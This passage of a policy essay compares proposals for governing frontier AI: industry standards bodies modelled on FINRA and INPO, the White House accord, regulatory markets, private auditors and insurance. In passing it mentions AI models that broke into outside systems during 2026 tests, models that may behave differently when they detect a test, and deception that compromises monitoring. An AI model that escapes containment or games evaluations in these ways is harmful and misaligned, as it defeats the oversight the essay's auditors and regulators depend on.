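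Emergency shutdowns, a rough measure of how well plants run, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. INPO's inspections hadn't prevented the damage, and the NRC had let the owner postpone a check by several weeks.

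INPO keeps its grades and reports confidential, which encourages plant operators to admit mistakes. In 1992, a campaign group lost a lawsuit seeking reports that INPO had shared with the NRC. People who live near a reactor therefore can't find out how INPO rates it.

### What FINRA and INPO depend on

A company can't easily leave either body. The law keeps brokers in FINRA, and insurance helps to keep utilities in INPO. Both bodies cover nearly their whole industry, so a careful member doesn't lose business to a careless firm outside. Both can also inspect their members' businesses. Most importantly, when either body fails, a public regulator can act using its own powers, as the SEC did in 1996 and the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

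Shared losses matter more to INPO than to FINRA. When one broker's misconduct hurts FINRA's other members, it does so mostly by reducing public confidence. AI developers already share losses in this way to a small extent, because the break-ins of 2026 led to demands for rules that would bind all of them. But no developer has to help pay for another's accident.

INPO also had an advantage because most American utilities were regional monopolies when it began, so their engineers could advise each other on safety without losing customers. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence partly to avoid helping its rivals. An AI industry body would probably need the law to compel the openness that INPO got through membership.

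### The July proposals

On 14 July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The federal government would oversee the body, and industry would provide most of its money. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. A month earlier, according to SiliconANGLE, Dario Amodei had suggested regulating AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation.

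The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangers such as hacking ability, help with biological weapons and attempts to evade safeguards, and work with national laboratories on national security. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Once the process had proved effective, models would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

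Such a body would fix some of the weaknesses of company frameworks, because a single developer could no longer change a test when its own model was about to fail. Its quarterly updates would also be far faster than ISO's. But Hassabis doesn't explain who would choose the pass mark. If a model gave novices some help with a pathogen, the body's board would apparently decide how much help was too much, so a mostly industry-funded organisation would decide how much risk the public should accept.

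He also doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, said he understood the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers. But he wanted a precise timetable for making the rules mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies met them.

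The plan was popular among technology executives. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis now agreed on outside testing before release and on a body that could limit access to dangerous models. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who usually opposes regulation, preferred this to direct government control.

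Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. The story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan. The new body would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would both have a larger part in setting safety standards. Including Wall Street might have been useful, since a bank that loses money when hackers use AI has a reason to want strict rules on hacking, though it has no special reason to want them on pathogens.

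The SEC was an odd choice, because it oversees securities and doesn't test software. Kahn explains that it has explicit statutory power to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Kahn calls it the only federal agency with this power, which isn't quite right, since FERC has a similar role over NERC. The SEC's existing power wouldn't cover the biological information a chatbot can provide, so Congress would have had to pass a law before the body could compel AI companies to join.

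### How the plan lost its government supervisor

Meta and Nvidia opposed the new body. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the most alarming predictions about AI "irresponsible" and unscientific. Nvidia has an obvious interest here, because developers would need fewer of its chips if they slowed down. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

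The White House drafted an executive order. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang objected publicly. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had not announced a launch.

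The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. This would be valuable because Google has already used its own definition of a release to decide when one of its commitments applied. It was still undecided whether the Authority would test models itself. Some members of the working group thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources for the job, according to 李, but they hadn't settled how to divide the work.

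The working group's candidates for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Its possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano are well qualified, but Christiano would be advising on standards for OpenAI, and Barnes's organisation might seek the Authority's approval as a tester. Because there are so few experts, the Authority could hardly avoid such conflicts and would need rules on when an adviser must step aside.

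### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after the report about the Authority, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of protection: technical controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board.

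Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Zuckerberg described it as a start. Meta and Nvidia could sign it without giving up their opposition to a standards body, because it doesn't create one.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline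 for finishing their work.

The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a sensible response to the summer's break-ins. If an auditor found in February that a company still ran hacking exercises on machines with an internet connection, the board committee would presumably hear about it, but the accord would impose no penalty if the company then did nothing. A regulator might still argue that the company had misled customers by promising controls it didn't have, and investors could make a similar case against a listed company, but nobody has tested either argument against this accord.

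| | FINRA | Standards Authority (planned) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public, by law | Membership rules undecided | Six companies that volunteered |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, with SEC approval | The Authority | Government and companies agreed the outline, and each company writes its own controls |
| Who pays | Members, through compulsory fees | Not announced | Each company |
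| Who appoints | Members elect some governors and the board appoints the rest | The companies' working group is considering candidates | Each company chooses its auditor and board committee |
| Who inspects | FINRA's examiners | Undecided, though it would certify auditors | The company's auditor |
| Who punishes | FINRA, subject to appeal to the SEC and the courts | Not set out | Nobody |

Like FINRA, the two AI arrangements depend on industry money and expertise, but so far they lack its compulsory membership and public supervisor. The Authority might still write good tests that a legislature could later make compulsory, and the accord has at least led Meta and Nvidia to accept outside auditors. But neither arrangement would stop a company determined to release a dangerous model.

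### Five questions about the design

The Council on Foreign Relations article considers a body like FINRA a reasonable way for rival developers to coordinate, but raises five problems, starting with independence. It compares industry funding with the fees that bond issuers paid to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. FINRA requires governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside it, but these public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest.

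The article proposes separating funding as well as personnel. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools but not for the body that defines what "safe" means. Institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. The article suggests pairing RAND, which has long done classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

The proposal doesn't identify a source of neutral funding, but writing a standard costs far less than testing large models, so a government or a few foundations could afford it. A compulsory levy might also work. Since 2002, American law has made listed companies pay for the board that writes their accounting standards, and a company that dislikes a new standard can't withhold its share. Developers would have much more leverage if their contributions were voluntary.

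The second problem is access. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would require developers to commit both money and access for several years, including access to models they use only internally. This would improve on Hassabis's plan, in which review happens up to 30 days before release. The Claude models that broke into outside systems did so during tests, so a review shortly before release could have come after the damage.

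For national security, the proposal calls for a small group with security clearance to tell the testers about real threats without writing the tests. The body would publish overall ratings, give detailed findings to the developer and classify the most dangerous details. The proposal also calls for settling these categories at the start because secrecy tends to spread. The NSA's unpublished criteria for "covered" models suggest that this concern is justified.

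The fourth problem is that other countries may not see an American body funded by American companies as legitimate. The proposal would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect funding for tests in areas such as privacy. A seat gives people outside the United States someone to object on their behalf, but few of the countries most often left out of AI governance are close American allies.

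The Council on Foreign Relations proposal is less convincing on the measurement problem. Because tests go out of date and models change, the body would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on one day. But a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, which is already a weakness of ISO/IEC 42001. The body would need at least a few fixed limits on results, even if it admitted that its measurements were uncertain.

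### Would it be a cartel?

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting those companies write them. He is not a neutral critic, because Cohere competes with them, but the same concern is also a serious one under antitrust law.

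In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A shared test for dangerous abilities would probably be lawful, since it helps customers compare products. An agreement to slow down development is legally riskier because it limits what competitors produce. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended a rule that stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors can't defend such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down for safety would be making a very similar argument.

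Government supervision can solve this problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were exempt from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC power over them. An AI body backed by a similar statute might get similar protection. The planned Authority has no such statute, so the companies' decision to go ahead alone makes a joint slowdown legally riskier and harder to enforce.

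A standard can also keep rivals out. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting. A proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by four votes. A plastic-pipe manufacturer sued one of the steel-pipe makers, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt that company from antitrust liability. If three developers choose the benchmarks that determine whose models need testing, they will have a similar opportunity to exclude rivals, and far fewer people will take part in the decision.

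An industry body poses the greatest risk to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to 李, the companies expected to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of evaluations, but the standards could cover these developers' models once the models were capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that these developers would have little say in the rules. Hassabis's requirement to fix critical faults after release would also be much harder for them to meet, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

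That doesn't make the requirement unfair. If a model can help someone make a pathogen and nobody can withdraw it after release, there is a good safety reason for stricter checks beforehand. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which should protect most start-ups and universities. He would also give open-source developers places on the board. Those places would be a stronger safeguard if the body had to publish its reasons for each benchmark and let an excluded company appeal to an outsider.

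### The case against a government agency

Some writers object to government supervision. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June. An AI regulator would therefore work for a president who could dismiss its head at will. Gadinis applies this criticism to the Treasury's plan too. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic makes this concern credible.

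Gadinis's preferred model is accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up an international committee in London to write accounting standards. He describes it as a club for its first quarter-century, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it reformed. In 2001 its members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Public regulators later gained a veto over appointments but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. For AI, a similar board would write the requirements and independent auditors would check that developers met them.

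This is a better design than either the Authority or the accord, because nobody on the board would work for a developer. But the history is evidence against leaving government out. The club reformed because the SEC had something it wanted, and the standards matter because governments made companies follow them. Without government involvement, every developer could ignore a standard from a board of independent AI experts, even an excellent one.

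Accounting boards have also given in to political pressure. In October 2008, as banks were failing, European governments wanted to let banks avoid reporting some losses. The international board changed its rules within days and skipped its usual consultation. The American board relaxed its own rules the following April, three weeks after members of Congress threatened to act if it didn't. An AI standards board would face similar pressure if a strict test might hold back a country's leading company.

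The libertarian Cato Institute is also sympathetic to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the White House accord as "in many ways a positive step" but found that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Companies can drop a voluntary rule without waiting for Congress, which is an advantage only when the rule is bad.

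Gadinis's objection is weaker at the state level. The president can't dismiss California's attorney general, who can already fine a developer for breaking its own framework. A state could require developers to meet an independent board's standard and enforce it even if the White House disapproved. The main threat to that arrangement is Congress, which has already considered overriding state AI laws.

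## Could private verifiers or insurers set the standards?

A single industry body would have no competitor to show that its tests were too slow, too costly or too weak. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments license several private regulators for AI and let developers choose among them. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies these regulators would oversee. Hadfield and Clark hope to solve two problems: governments struggle to turn laws into technical tests, and the industry committees that could write the tests have no mandate to decide how much harm society should accept.

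### How a regulatory market would work

The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this result. Every developer must hire one but can switch to another. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, inspects its clients and can fine them. It competes for clients on cost and efficiency. In theory it can't compete by being lax, because the government would take away its licence for missing the required result.

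Hadfield and Clark suggest starting with a broad principle for biological weapons. A licensed tester would have to provide "high confidence" that terrorists and other non-state attackers couldn't use a model to get better at producing dangerous toxins. An expert group would decide what counts as high confidence and might add numerical limits later.

There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to measure results against, so the government would have to judge the testers by their methods, which requires the expertise it lacked in the first place. The expert group would also be deciding how much risk the public should accept.

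Numerical limits are easier to set for everyday behaviour. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer. They add that the standard's effect on the quality and cost of the models is still unknown.

The frontier industry may also be too small for this kind of market. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers couldn't support several competing regulators. They argue that a government could oversee five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 AI companies, but this advantage disappears when there are only a handful of frontier developers. The game-theory model in *Both eyes open* (2023) assumes a government strong enough to require every company that deploys advanced AI to use at least one regulator. Hadfield and Clark concede that their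 proposal can't create the political will for such a requirement.

The proposal is more attractive for countries without a frontier developer. Each country could license only the private regulators it trusted, and a developer could enter several markets by satisfying one regulator licensed in all of them. A small country could therefore benefit from checks paid for by larger countries, and still withdraw the regulator's licence if it disagreed.

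### Protection from lawsuits in return for oversight

Dean Ball's version, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit developers every year. In return, victims could no longer sue a certified developer for harm that users caused by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to run a fraud, for example, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer.

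Ball compares frontier AI to the telephone network, whose operators don't pay for frauds that people commit by phone. Without similar protection for AI developers, he argues, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards, in whatever order lawsuits arrived. The protection wouldn't cover a reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developer, or harm from a company's own use of its models. Victims could still sue if a model got out of an internal test and hacked them, as happened in 2026.

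Ball recognises that developers might flock to the most lenient body. He would therefore let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the legal protection of all its clients, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. Ball calls this a blunt instrument for serious misconduct. It would also become harder to use as more companies chose the same body, since revoking its licence might expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

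Ball's plan would give the public less control than Hadfield and Clark's. His commission would judge whether a private body was competent but would have no broad power to write rules. Legislators might set numerical targets once they had more data, but until then the private bodies would choose how much risk to tolerate.

California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. State-approved private organisations would have certified AI models, which would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill didn't pass that year, but California enacted SB 53, which has neither private certifiers nor a legal shield. Outside checks have since made more progress without the shield, through Illinois's audit requirement and Governor Newsom's order to study mandatory verification.

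### What an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how private auditors could use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, and proposes four levels of assurance. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could do such audits, including METR and UL Solutions.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
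|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed models and deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Safety cases, decision records, samples of logs, and staff from several departments | Sophisticated fraud and faults outside the samples | $1 million or more |
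| 3, high | Several years | All models, staff and processes, with records of computing use | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Possibly several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. According to the paper, the two highest levels were not achievable in January 2026, but level 3 might be ready by early 2027 with enough investment.

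Auditors need to examine the whole company because a sound report on one product can mislead readers about the others. A public chatbot may be well protected while staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. An audit of the chatbot alone would also have missed the badly isolated hacking exercises of 2026. To protect secrets, auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored computers. The company shouldn't see the test questions, since it could train its model to pass them.

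Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors' independence by barring lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, requiring a gap between working for a developer and auditing it, and creating a public-interest body to inspect the auditors. They also want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client. Other industries often treat getting 10% or 15% of a firm's fees from one client as a threat to independence. A firm that audited only six frontier developers, for equal fees, would get about 17% from each, so a specialist auditor would struggle to stay below either limit.

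The White House accord doesn't say who is qualified to assess a company or what counts as independent, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different assessments, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is correct. The companies are due to hire their auditors by the end of December.

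#### Auditing without a standard

An auditor normally checks whether a company meets a standard that someone else has written. If a developer has promised to block 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, the auditor can repeat the test and report the result. If it has promised "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor must either confirm only that some safeguards exist, which means little, or decide what counts as appropriate and so write part of the standard.

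Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI has no agreed and sufficiently detailed audit criteria. Until such criteria exist, they want auditors to draw on laws, international standards, industry practice and the company's own promises, with experts filling the gaps. They also want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and decide what counts as failure. This is a reasonable way to find faults, but it gives a private firm, usually paid by the developer, some say over how much danger the public accepts.

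Even a level 4 audit can't make up for a weak standard.

### When insurance makes companies safer

An insurer can set a standard by making it a condition of cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has already produced a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. According to Desai, the company and an accountants' association now offer certification alongside a conventional security audit, with new tests every quarter.

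But insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents (moral hazard). Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect its clients, charge careless ones more, make them pay part of each loss and fund safety research. But it can also underprice the risk to win customers, or reward box-ticking. Trout works for the company behind AIUC-1, which didn't fund the research.

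Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer. Customers already punish everyday faults by leaving. Managers who expect to move on in a few years have little reason to prepare for a disaster that has never happened, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. A yearly premium makes them pay for that risk now.

#### Pricing a catastrophe

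Setting the premium is difficult because nobody has the accident records needed to estimate the chance of a frontier AI catastrophe. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 each year, $10 billion of cover should cost about $1 million a year before expenses and profit. If it is 1 in 100, the same cover should cost about $100 million.

Trout replies that insurers are used to uncertain risks and charge more for them. European rules also require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. That prepares them for a loss expected once in 200 years, but gives them little reason to study one expected once in 10,000. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with the ordinary risks of using AI, and much less with the "fundamentally uncertain risks" of developing frontier models. They seem right that those risks are hard to price, but an insurer can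 insist on obvious precautions without knowing the exact price.

#### Limited liability and pooled cover

A company can't lose more than it owns, so it may ignore the part of a disaster that it could never pay for. Trout finds little evidence that this is a serious problem among the major developers. That may be true of most accidents, but not of the worst ones. Ten million deaths, valued at only $1 million each, would come to $10 trillion, which no developer could pay and no insurer would cover.

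Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement for catastrophe cover, meant to bring the leading developers under one specialised insurer. Ideally, the developers would own it jointly, so that each would help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to check on them, as American nuclear operators do. The law would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer with a captive is in effect insuring itself.

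Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete, while Trout prefers an insurance monopoly. For the few companies at the frontier, Trout has the better argument, because insurers competing for five or six large clients would be tempted to underprice the risk and overlook poor precautions. The members of a joint insurer might agree on lenient rules, but they would at least share the losses if those rules failed.

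### Choosing between a strict and a lenient verifier

All these proposals can fail if the developer chooses and pays the organisation that checks it, as the implant maker PIP did. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 10% chance of a serious gap in its filters. A strict verifier charges $2 million and finds 90% of such gaps, while a lenient one charges $1 million and finds 30%. Fixing a gap before release costs the developer $200 million in delay. If the verifier misses a gap, users do $1 billion of harm, of which the developer ends up paying $100 million. The developer's expected costs, in millions of dollars, are

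strict: 2 + (0.1 × 0.9 × 200) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 100) = 21

lenient: 1 + (0.1 × 0.3 × 200) + (0.1 × 0.7 × 100) = 14.

Choosing the lenient verifier saves the developer $7 million and costs everyone else an extra $54 million in expected harm. Neither company has to be corrupt for this to happen. Most of the developer's saving comes from fewer delays.

| Arrangement | Developer's cost with strict verifier | Developer's cost with lenient verifier | Developer prefers |
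|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $21 million | $14 million | Lenient |
| Same, with full protection from lawsuits over misuse | $20 million | $7 million | Lenient |
| All developers pay into a pool, but each still chooses | $19 million, plus levy | $13 million, plus levy | Lenient |
| Verifier owes $200 million for each missed gap and raises its fee to match | $23 million | $28 million | Strict |
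| Regulator assigns the verifier | No choice | No choice | Doesn't matter |

Legal protection like Ball's makes the lenient verifier more attractive, so the threat to revoke its licence matters a great deal. If five such developers all used the lenient verifier, it would have about a 30% chance of missing a gap in at least one of their models, compared with 5% for the strict one. If the commission always revoked the licence after a miss, the threat would work as long as losing protection cost each developer more than about $51 million. That threshold would be higher if developers expected the commission to hesitate.

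Pooling the fees changes little by itself, because the developer can still avoid delays by picking a lenient verifier. It works better if the regulator assigns verifiers, since they can then no longer win clients by being lenient. But this would also remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to reduce costs and improve methods. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, but from level 3 upwards they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

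The best evidence for changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid from a central pool and subject to repeat checks. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much random assignment achieved alone. Repeat checks are also much easier on chimney smoke than on an AI model, which may behave differently if it detects a test.

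Making a verifier liable works only if it can pay damages. A testing charity with $10 million could lose no more than that for missing a gap, so a lenient verifier would again be cheaper. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors who earn modest fees but face large potential liabilities would refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. They suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, while ensuring that victims still have someone to sue.

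The law could instead make the developer pay $300 million of the harm from each missed gap. The developer's expected costs would again be $23 million and $28 million, so it should prefer the strict verifier. But an overconfident developer that put the chance of a gap at 1% instead of 10% would still choose the lenient one. An insurer that knew the true chance could correct this mistake by charging $3 million for cover with the strict verifier and $21 million with the lenient one. The insurer would have good reason to get the price right, since it would lose money if the verifier missed a gap.
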